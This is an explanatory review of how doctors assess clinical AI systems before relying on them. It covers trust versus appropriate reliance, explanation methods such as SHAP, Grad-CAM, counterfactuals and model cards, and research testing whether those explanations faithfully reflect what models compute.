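# How doctors inspect medical AI before relying on it, and how far their inspection can justify trust

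## What does it mean for a doctor to inspect an AI system before trusting it?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in medical data to produce a diagnosis, a forecast or a proposed treatment for a particular patient. Most of these systems give advice, while a doctor makes the decision and carries the legal and ethical responsibility for it. This protects patients only if the doctor can tell good advice from bad. Doctors seem well equipped to do that, since they know the medicine and have strong reasons to look closely. Many people therefore expect that if developers let doctors see how a system works, doctors will trust it about as much as it deserves.

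A doctor inspects an AI system by examining evidence about it before relying on it. The evidence may be test results, documentation, the system's track record in the same hospital, or an explanation of a single output, such as a list of the symptoms that most influenced a suggested diagnosis.

### Four kinds of clinical AI

Image classifiers sort pictures into categories. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions in photographs as benign or malignant, with AI advice whose correctness the researchers controlled. A dermatologist doing this task can look at the same picture as the software and immediately form an independent view.

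Risk scores are harder to check on the spot. They use the data in a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event, e.g. that an inpatient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The outcome is known only hours or days after the score, and treatment may have changed it by then. Such forecasting is now common in US hospitals. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 71 percent of them reported in 2024 that they used predictive AI within their electronic record system.

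A treatment recommender proposes an action. One system compares a new brain cancer patient with earlier ones and suggests how many radiotherapy beams to use and at what angles. Medical physicists and oncologists then review the plan. People seem to want more evidence before they accept treatment recommendations from AI. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked a mixed panel of staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals how much transparency they would need before accepting five uses of AI, from a public symptom chatbot to treatment recommendation. The panel wanted more transparency for uses it saw as riskier.

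Language models can supply a diagnosis together with a page of reasoning for it. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), three physicians from three institutions read the step-by-step reasoning of two models without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the model whose professional competence they were willing to trust. Such reasoning is easy for doctors to read because it looks much like a colleague's case notes, but it may not record how the model reached its answer.

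### Three moments of inspection

A hospital can inspect a system before buying it, and the most useful evidence at that stage is a test on its own patients. For example, the developer of the sepsis score sold by Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, had advertised good performance, but *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts that external validation gave an AUROC of 0.63. External validation means testing on patients from places or periods that the developer did not use to build the model. The AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would reach 0.5. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted local proof that a tool "works safely in our patients and in our hospital".

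Many hospitals that adopt machine learning models do not evaluate most of them for accuracy or bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 62.6 percent of adopting hospitals evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2023, and 70.7 percent did in 2024. For bias, the figures were 45 and 56.9 percent. Some hospitals may have run these checks only after signing the contract.

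Doctors can also inspect a tool while learning to use it. Training and familiarity strengthen clinicians' trust, according to the review *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, but more trust is good only if the tool deserves it. A little technical knowledge doesn't necessarily change what people ask for. After Bjelogrlic and colleagues briefed their panel for up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and the limits of each, the panel's transparency requirements barely changed.

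At the bedside, a doctor has to judge an AI tool's output for one patient. As Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, a doctor may know that a tool is right 95 percent of the time and still have to decide whether the output on the screen belongs to the other 5 percent. Average accuracy cannot settle that, but an explanation of the output might, which is why so much of the hope for explanations concerns their use at the bedside.

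### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude that a system can be depended on when something is at stake. Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, which ties trust to "uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, which an observer can record whatever the user says about trust. The two often go together, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A doctor short of time may follow a tool they doubt, and one who trusts a tool may still set its advice aside when a mistake would be grave.

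Studies do not always distinguish trust from reliance. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* measured behavioural trust partly by asking physicians whether a model's output was persuasive enough to make them revise their own decision. Their answers are stated intentions, not evidence that they relied on the model.

Patients need doctors to have appropriate reliance on an AI system, which means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. High trust and high reliance are therefore not good in themselves. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, or automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

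A numerical example shows how far a doctor's reliance on an AI can diverge from the quality of the doctor's decisions. In the framework of Schoeffer and colleagues, the number of correct final decisions is the number of times the doctor follows right advice plus the number of times the doctor overrides wrong advice. In this example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, so overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer and overriding right advice always gives a wrong one. The doctor works through the cases without explanations in one version of the example and with them in the other.

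| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 | 78 |
| Right advice overridden (under-reliance) | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 15 | 17 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 5 | 3 |
| All advice followed | 91 | 95 |
| Cases that end correctly | 81 | 81 |

With explanations, the doctor follows the system's advice in 95 cases instead of 91, but the patients are no better off. The doctor rejects correct advice in two fewer cases but also catches two fewer errors, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. Researchers using a survey might well consider the explanations a success, because the doctor agrees with the system more often.

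Meanwhile, the doctor's own contribution has shrunk. Nine random overrides would leave 74.6 cases correct on average, so the doctor's judgement about which nine to override added 6.4 correct cases. Five random overrides would leave 77 correct on average, so the doctor's judgement now adds 4. The highest possible total has also fallen, from 89 to 85, because five overrides can correct at most five errors.

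The reverse can also happen, when two explanations change accuracy in the same direction but reliance in opposite directions. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for a tool that is 70 percent accurate. Each raises the share of correct final decisions from 50 to 60 percent, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The first reduces the share of advice that people follow from 50 to 30 percent, and all the advice they still follow is right. The second raises that share from 50 to 90 percent, and every remaining override is a mistake.

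The example has only two options, but real treatment choices have more, so a doctor can reject a bad recommendation and then choose another bad option. The table also counts the doctor as following the AI in cases where the doctor would have given the same answer alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human recommendation. Suppose the doctor's unaided answers would have matched the AI's in 85 of the 100 cases. Of the 15 disagreements, the doctor then accepted the AI's recommendation in 6 without explanations and in 10 with them. Reliance by this definition rose from 40 to 67 percent, so the effect of the explanations looks much larger than it does in the table, where the number of cases rose from 91 to 95.

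To measure reliance this way, researchers have to know what the person would have decided alone. Most now ask for an answer before they show the advice, as Küper and colleagues did with the dermatologists. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. They also found that 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so much of the general evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people who lack the expertise that is supposed to make doctors good inspectors.

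### Careful judgement and rules of thumb

The usual reason for expecting experts to do better comes from psychological theories of persuasion from the 1980s, which distinguish two ways of reaching a judgement. In systematic processing, a person examines the content of the evidence, while in heuristic processing they apply a rule of thumb to a surface feature, such as "an authority has approved it" or "it explains itself, so it must be good". Systematic processing takes ability and motivation, and people who lack either tend to fall back on rules of thumb. Nobody can examine everything, and many of these rules work well enough.

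*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applies this distinction to AI in a framework called MATCH, which stands for model attributes, affordances (the features through which the system presents itself to users), trustworthiness cues, and heuristics. Three attributes give grounds for trust. Ability is what the AI can do, including how accurate it is and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. Benevolence is about the purpose its makers built it for. Process integrity is how soundly it reaches its outputs, for example whether its logic is free of flaws.

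Users cannot perceive any of these directly. They see cues, meaning any information in the system that can contribute to a judgement of trustworthiness: the predictions themselves, an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate, even the look of the screen. Liao and Sundar accordingly treat transparency as material for a judgement about trust, which may come out either way. They call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

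- The makers use it truthfully, without intent to deceive.
- It is relevant to the ability, benevolence or process integrity of the model. A sleek design fails here.
- It leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust, i.e. trust that matches the attribute behind the cue.

Researchers can test whether users' trust is calibrated by varying the quality of the model and seeing whether trust varies with it. When such a test is too expensive, Liao and Sundar propose checking whether users are able and motivated to process information systematically, or whether the cue avoids triggering an unfounded rule of thumb. If either is true, the cue will probably calibrate trust.

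HealthChecker, an app invented to illustrate the model, suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms and sends them to the patient's doctor for verification. One imagined user, Eric, is a patient who is keen on new technology but has no special knowledge of medicine or AI. The other, Jessie, is a primary care doctor who is only moderately familiar with AI and usually cautious about it. Both see an explanation that ranks the symptoms by their importance for the diagnosis.

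Liao and Sundar expect this explanation to calibrate Jessie's trust well, because a doctor can reason about the listed symptoms and so assess the process behind the diagnosis. They expect it to calibrate Eric's trust badly, because he can't assess the content and is likely to trust too much, taking the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They rate the bare diagnosis the same way. They see little difference between Jessie and Eric when the system shows accuracy figures, since neither is highly proficient with such metrics.

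These ratings come from theory and from earlier studies of other users, and Liao and Sundar recommend checking them with real people. The case of Jessie can be read as a prediction that doctors who see explanations will trust a sound model more and a faulty one less, and will catch more of its errors. This prediction depends on at least two assumptions built into the persona. The first is that doctors, like Jessie, have the time and attention to think each explanation through. Liao and Sundar cite evidence that explanations help less, or do harm, when people work under cognitive constraints, which are common in a busy clinic. The second is that the ranked symptoms match what the model computed. Doctors can use their medical knowledge to judge whether the list makes clinical sense, but a list can make sense without accurately describing the calculation.

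### How cues reach the doctor

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives. In their model, how well the two match depends on whether cues are relevant, available, detected and utilised, i.e. interpreted correctly and given suitable weight. The first two conditions are up to the system and those who supply it, and the other two are up to the user. A sepsis score's results on local patients would be a highly relevant cue, but they don't help a doctor if the hospital never ran the test, if nobody opens the link to the results, or if one memorable failure outweighs them in the doctor's mind. A doctor can therefore handle every available cue sensibly and still be wrong about the system. Schlicker and colleagues call such a judgement justified though inaccurate. The remedy is better cues,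 since more diligence would not help.

In this model, a tool's actual trustworthiness also depends on the user's standards. A tool that is right on 85 percent of cases may be good enough for a novice who is right less often alone, but too weak for an expert who is right more often. A doctor's perception of a tool may therefore differ from its test results without being mistaken. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports discrepancies between physicians' ratings of language models' capability and the models' scores on standard benchmarks. The physicians may have misjudged the models, but they may also have noticed qualities that benchmarks often leave out, such as the coherence of a diagnostic interview.

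Many of the cues that reach a doctor are other people's judgments, such as a developer's accuracy figure, a certifier's label or an endorsement from hospital management. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and each reflects the standards and mistakes of whoever produced it. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 10 of 11 health professionals named proven validity as a condition for trusting the tool's result, and 5 said it mattered that colleagues trusted and used it. Of the 20 patients, 8 said they would trust the system as long as their doctor did. In the HealthChecker example, Eric can see the ratings that doctors like Jessie give to its diagnoses. Liao and Sundar count those ratings among his most reliable cues, but his trust will be misplaced if Jessie's is.

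## Which tools show a doctor how a model reached its output?

Doctors can compare an explanation with what they know about the patient, which they can't do with an accuracy figure or a certificate. Developers offer several kinds of explanation, but each covers less than the doctor wants to know. For example, a ranking of measurements shows which ones raised a patient's sepsis score, but the doctor may want to know why the patient is getting worse.

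Local explanations concern a model's output for one patient, while global explanations describe its behaviour across all patients. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* describes both for a model that detects thickened heart muscle from electrocardiograms. The top features in the global ranking included certain wave heights and shapes that cardiologists recognise as signs of the condition. The local explanation shows which abnormalities contributed to a given patient's result. A hospital can use a global ranking to judge whether the model's logic makes medical sense in general, but not to explain an individual result, because a measurement that hardly matters for most patients may dominate the score of someone with an extreme value.

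Most explanation tools are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after the model has run. The explanation the doctor sees may therefore differ from what the model computed.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. The doctor usually sees these scores as a bar chart, with, for example, a long bar for the patient's lactate level and a shorter one for age. Clinicians value these scores because they can compare them with their own judgement, according to *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation*.

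For data in tables, the most common method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It uses the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. For a risk score, SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline, such as the average risk of all patients.

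Suppose a sepsis model estimates a baseline risk of 10 percent. With only the patient's lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, it estimates 20 percent. With only age it estimates 15 percent, and with both it estimates 35 percent. Together the two inputs raise the estimate by 25 points, but each input's share of that increase depends on which one the model receives first.

| | Lactate adds | Age adds |
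|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 10 points (10 to 20) | 15 points (20 to 35) |
| Age first, then lactate | 20 points (15 to 35) | 5 points (10 to 15) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 points | 10 points |

The Shapley values always add up to the whole rise, which is 25 points here. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

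The sum runs over every set S of inputs without i, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all possible input orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this share is one half for each S.

In practice, most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, and the result depends on who those patients are. A lactate level may be high compared with patients on an ordinary ward but low compared with patients in intensive care. The number of input sets also doubles with every added input. A model with 55 inputs has about 36 quadrillion sets, so the software has to estimate the result or use a shortcut that suits the type of model.

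Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, changes the inputs step by step from a baseline patient's values to the actual patient's and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, applied it to a neural network that estimates whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The network takes 55 features recorded at many times, and the method scores each feature at each time. For one patient, the amount of oxygen the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission had by far the largest effect, 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The clinicians in the study saw only five to seven features per patient, because a full chart would have been unreadable.

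An attribution chart doesn't show how inputs work together. In the sepsis example, lactate adds 10 points alone and 20 points on top of age, but the chart shows a single bar of 15. Another model, in which lactate always adds 15 points and age always adds 10, would produce the same chart. If the patient's lactate returned to its baseline, the risk would fall to 15 percent in the first model and to 20 percent in the second. The doctor therefore can't tell from the chart how the score would change if one input changed.

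The factor with the longest bar is also not necessarily the cause of the illness. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research group, gives the example of a patient whom an AI system flags for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will naturally work that into an account of the patient's illness, but low blood pressure is often a result of sepsis, so it may not explain how the patient fell ill. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* makes the general point that an attribution shows what contributed to the model's output, which doesn't by itself establish a causal mechanism or a treatment that would work.

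### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual shows what would have to be different for the output to change. Brown and colleagues used software that moves a patient's predicted risk out of the top 5 percent by replacing as few of the patient's features as possible with values from other patients. For one patient, the replacements were a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. The screen shows the doctor the patient's real measurements as one line and the replacements as another. Developers can do something similar with images by having a generative model redraw the picture.

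A doctor could mistake the list of replacements for treatment goals, which would be dangerous in the case of oxygen. Staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so a model can learn to associate a high supply with danger. Turning the supply down would lower the score but might harm the patient. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. The interviewees valued counterfactuals because they pointed towards action, but Haas and colleagues caution that developers must carefully constrain the suggested changes before anyone derives treatment from them.

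Rule-based explanations list conditions that are enough to produce the output. Anchors, the method used in both studies, searches for a short rule that keeps the prediction stable when other inputs change. One of Brown and colleagues' rules required a lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, about five hours later, a heart rate above 92, more than 20 breaths a minute and supplemental oxygen. If a patient meets these four conditions, changes elsewhere in the record are unlikely to take them out of the top 5 percent of risk. The rule doesn't weight the conditions, so the doctor can't tell whether lactate matters more than heart rate. It also doesn't cover patients who are at high risk for other reasons.

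### Saliency maps

An image classifier takes pixels as input, but a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so saliency maps mark regions of the image. One widely used method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that ranks it as one of the two most common explanation techniques in dermatology.

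Grad-CAM uses the feature maps in a late layer of the network. Each feature map is a coarse grid laid over the image, and each cell records how strongly one learned pattern is present in that part of the picture. The calculation for a label such as melanoma has four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, i.e. how much the melanoma score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
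2. Average the gradients over each map. The average is the weight of that map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and lay it on top as colour.

The heat map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the kth feature map and αₖ is its average gradient. For example, a network might have just two feature maps, with weights α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.2. In a cell over the mole, the maps have the values 4 and 5, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the cell lights up. In a cell over healthy skin, the values are 1 and 5, so the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes zero, and the cell stays blank.

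A dermatologist who sees the bright spot can tell that the support for melanoma came from the mole, but not which pattern produced it, because the third step merged all the patterns into one number. The pattern could have been the ragged border, the uneven colour or the ink that a surgeon had drawn around the mole. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) criticises saliency maps for showing where the model focused but not what it focused on. Keeping the separate maps would help only a little, because the network learns its patterns from data and many of them have no medical name.

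The fourth step also deletes evidence against the label, so a blank area may be irrelevant or may count strongly against melanoma. In addition, the grid is coarse. Many common networks reduce a photograph 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth colours on the screen make the map look more precise than it is.

### Similar cases and prototypes

Doctors learn to recognise diseases from examples, and similar-case retrieval presents the model's output as examples too. The software typically turns each image into a list of numbers taken from inside the model, then searches a library of diagnosed cases for the images whose numbers are closest to the patient's. The doctor sees the new lesion next to a few of the closest matches.

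The usefulness of the comparison depends on which cases the software can choose from. In Xu and colleagues' version, all the retrieved images have the same label as the prediction. If the model wrongly predicts melanoma, the doctor sees only melanomas, and none of the harmless moles that may look just as similar. Contrasting cases can fill that gap. According to *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), the developers of CheXplain, a system for chest X-rays, included them because physicians had said they often compare normal and abnormal images. With either kind of case, the doctor has to guess whether the software matched the images on the lesion or on something else, such as the lighting.

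During training, a prototype model learns a set of prototypes, which are parts of training images. It then classifies a new image by how closely parts of that image resemble the prototypes. The explanation therefore shows a step in the model's own calculation, whereas retrieval adds similar cases after the prediction. Nicolson and colleagues built a prototype model to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound scan. Its explanation for an estimate of 30 weeks is, in effect, that parts of the scan resemble parts of earlier scans of 30-week fetuses. The clinician sees these images together with heat maps.

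This format is meant to resemble the way clinicians think. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, tried it, and some wrote that the explanations helped while others found them "very confusing". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the comparisons did not match the way some participants judge a scan by eye. Participants had each used about eight image features to make their own estimates, and a resemblance between two image patches doesn't show which of those features, if any, the model relied on.

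### Confidence scores

Many systems show only a label and a percentage, which is supposed to indicate the model's confidence. This was the simplest of the four displays that Xu and colleagues tested with 153 primary care physicians. The others were Grad-CAM, similar images and a written explanation.

A classifier typically computes a raw score for each label and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Raw scores of 2 for melanoma and 0 for a harmless mole become 88 and 12 percent, since e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. Raw scores of 10 and 8 would give the same percentages, because the percentages depend only on how far apart the labels' scores are. A classifier with only these two labels, like the one in Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people, will divide 100 percent between them even if the photograph shows a wart.

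Developers can check the percentages against past patients. If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 predictions made with 90 percent confidence are correct. A doctor can use the percentages to decide which outputs to review more closely. But they don't explain why the model reached an output, so the doctor has no reasons to compare with the patient's symptoms.

### Written explanations

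A language model can write an explanation in ordinary clinical prose. The information developers give the model determines how closely that explanation relates to the diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues generated their explanations with GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that handles both images and text. A separate classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then gave reasons for it. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V matched the mole to textbook signs of melanoma, such as one half having a different shape from the other. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented signs, but more often relied on criteria that the picture met only partly or unclearly. Current language models are far more capable, but the weakness comes partly from asking a model to justify a given label, which invites a one-sided answer. Three dermatologists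 rated the quality of the explanations, along with the heat maps and similar images, and reached only fair to moderate agreement.

A language model can also write an explanation from attribution scores. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a heart rhythm monitor that uses a language model to turn SHAP values into short reports. Of 12 cardiologists who read the reports, 11 agreed that the reports increased trust in the prediction, and 9 said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. They had no version without reports for comparison. Such text has some connection to the classifier's output, but it has the same gaps as the bar chart, and fluent sentences can easily present a contribution as a cause.

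In a third arrangement, the language model both makes the diagnosis and writes the explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave radiologists such output in different formats, including a plain answer, a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could account for the findings, and a chain of thought, which presents the steps towards one conclusion.

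### Documentation of the whole model

A doctor needs documentation to find out whether the developers trained the model on patients like the one being treated, because none of these displays shows this. A model card is a short document in which developers state what a model is for, what data they trained it on, how it performed in tests and where its use would be unsafe. A "model facts" label condenses such information to about a page for clinicians, rather like the label on a medicine.

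*Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) describes an interview study in which pathologists wanted to know what kind of data an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer had learned from and how conservative or liberal its decisions were. An accuracy figure doesn't show how conservative or liberal a tool is. Suppose two tools are each wrong on 10 of 100 biopsies. One misses eight cancers and raises two false alarms, while the other misses two and raises eight. Both are 90 percent accurate, but a pathologist should double-check the negative results of the first and the positive results of the second.

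Documentation, like an accuracy figure, doesn't show whether the output for a particular patient is correct. It may also go out of date when the developer updates the model or the hospital's patients change, and its authors may not know what readers need. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines.

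### What clinicians say they want

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The need varies with the task. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less use for a complex explanation when software assigns a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from another lung disease. An HIV clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would probably open the explanation only if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own. That saves time, but a doctor who does this will not examine cases in which they and the AI make the same mistake.

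Clinicians usually prefer feature attribution for data in tables. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians all three types of explanation for each of five patients and asked them to rate, from −2 to +2, whether each one had increased their trust in the prediction. Attribution averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attribution also scored highest for understanding the model. The differences were small, and those in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type in general at the end. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had judged that they looked high risk, so we cannot tell from the ratings which explanation would make a doctor suspicious of a bad prediction.

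The heart specialists in Haas and colleagues' study also preferred SHAP, for its intuitive graphics, and considered Anchors too superficial. Haas and colleagues report that ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also favoured SHAP over two alternatives because it seemed simple. The result depends on which other tools are offered. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the specialists who run heart-lung machines during operations chose a decision tree over a probability chart and a counterfactual. One of them liked that it left room for "my own decision making". For medical images, Wagner and Schlippe's physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report describing what is there.

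Many clinicians would like to combine methods, as long as each one is brief. In Brown and colleagues' study, 18 of 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 30 preferred a chart of the top few features to a complete one. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh judged explanations of a model for risks in pregnancy. They preferred a mixture of SHAP and fuzzy rules, which use graded categories instead of sharp cut-offs, in 30 of 42 choices. Eleven clinicians chose the mixture in each of the two easier cases, but only 8 did in the high-risk one. All 14 had less than five years of clinical experience, so more senior doctors might choose differently. Haas and colleagues recommend showing a quick overview first, with details for those who want them.

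Clinicians' reasons for liking an explanation matter as much as the rankings. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Other interviewees said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider their view. Checking an explanation against medical knowledge is sensible, but a doctor who simply prefers whichever explanation matches their existing opinion will learn little from it about the model.

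Doctors also want explanations to say what is causing the patient's condition, which most of these tools don't do. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) summarises a study based on clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. Satisfaction is a weak guide to usefulness, and a counterfactual may please patients because it sounds like advice on how to get better.

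Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or a mechanistic explanation. The oxygen example shows that even a counterfactual justifies an intervention only if the model has captured cause and effect, and a model trained to predict deterioration may not have.

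Popularity is a poor basis for choosing among the tools. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution methods such as heat maps often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their relationship to clinicians' decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used examples or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

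## Does the explanation show what the model actually did?

When clinicians rate an explanation, they mostly rate its plausibility, meaning whether it looks right to an expert. A faithful explanation matches what the model computed, whether or not it looks right. In one project covered by *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), developers emphasised how interpretable the model was, while clinicians looked for clinical plausibility, and the two groups disagreed about how useful SHAP was.

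A doctor who reads an explanation can judge only whether it is plausible. Suppose two sepsis models both give a patient a risk of 35 percent. One relies on lactate, and the other relies mainly on which ward the patient is in, because many earlier sepsis patients were treated there. If the explanation software puts lactate at the top of the chart for both models, the doctor sees the same chart and can't use medical knowledge to tell which model is behind it. To find out, someone has to change the inputs or the model and observe what happens to the output and the explanation.

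An implausible explanation is ambiguous too. If the chart ranks the ward as the most important feature, either the model relies on the ward or the software has misdescribed a sound model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a faithful explanation may be clinically uninformative if the model relies on confounders, features that accompany a disease without being part of it. A doctor might still want to see such an explanation because it would expose the model's fault.

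### Scrambling the model

If an explanation stays the same when the model changes, it can't be faithful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they redrew the map and measured how much it resembled the original. A fully scrambled network retains nothing it learned, so its map should look very different.

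Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were made random. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces a score back through the network and discards negative signals, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws outlines and needs no training. Outlines look sensible to viewers because they follow the object in the image.

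Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of the network's layers. The method multiplies the network's sensitivity by the difference between the picture and a baseline, so the bird can appear in the map even when the sensitivities are meaningless. Someone inspecting the map by eye could easily have missed that the scrambling had mixed up which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. Once the comparison took this into account, the map's similarity to the original fell to zero almost immediately.

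In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The medical equivalent would be a map that looks the same whether the model was trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses or with diagnoses assigned at random.

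Passing these tests is weak evidence that a map shows what the network used, because a map that marked exactly the areas the network ignored would also change when the network was scrambled. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it treats low similarity between the maps before and after scrambling as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed.

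### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often check instead whether a saliency map marks the place where a radiologist sees the disease. A benchmark published in 2022 tested seven saliency methods this way on ten findings in chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others did the same task independently to show how well humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its strongest point landed inside the outline 29 percent less often than the point chosen by the second group of radiologists. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes.

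Grad-CAM still locates findings less accurately than radiologists when applied to newer networks. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 520 findings from the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's strongest point fell inside the outline for 57.5 percent of findings with a conventional image network and 38.1 percent with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists.

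Some of the hits also occur because anatomy is predictable. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned each map into a box, then moved the box without resizing it, for example to the centre of the image. By a lenient measure of overlap, a box in a fixed position counted as locating every enlarged heart, because the heart is always in about the same place. In one collection of X-rays, the original boxes were more accurate than the displaced ones for only two to four of seven findings, depending on the network and method. In the other collection, they were more accurate for two of eight.

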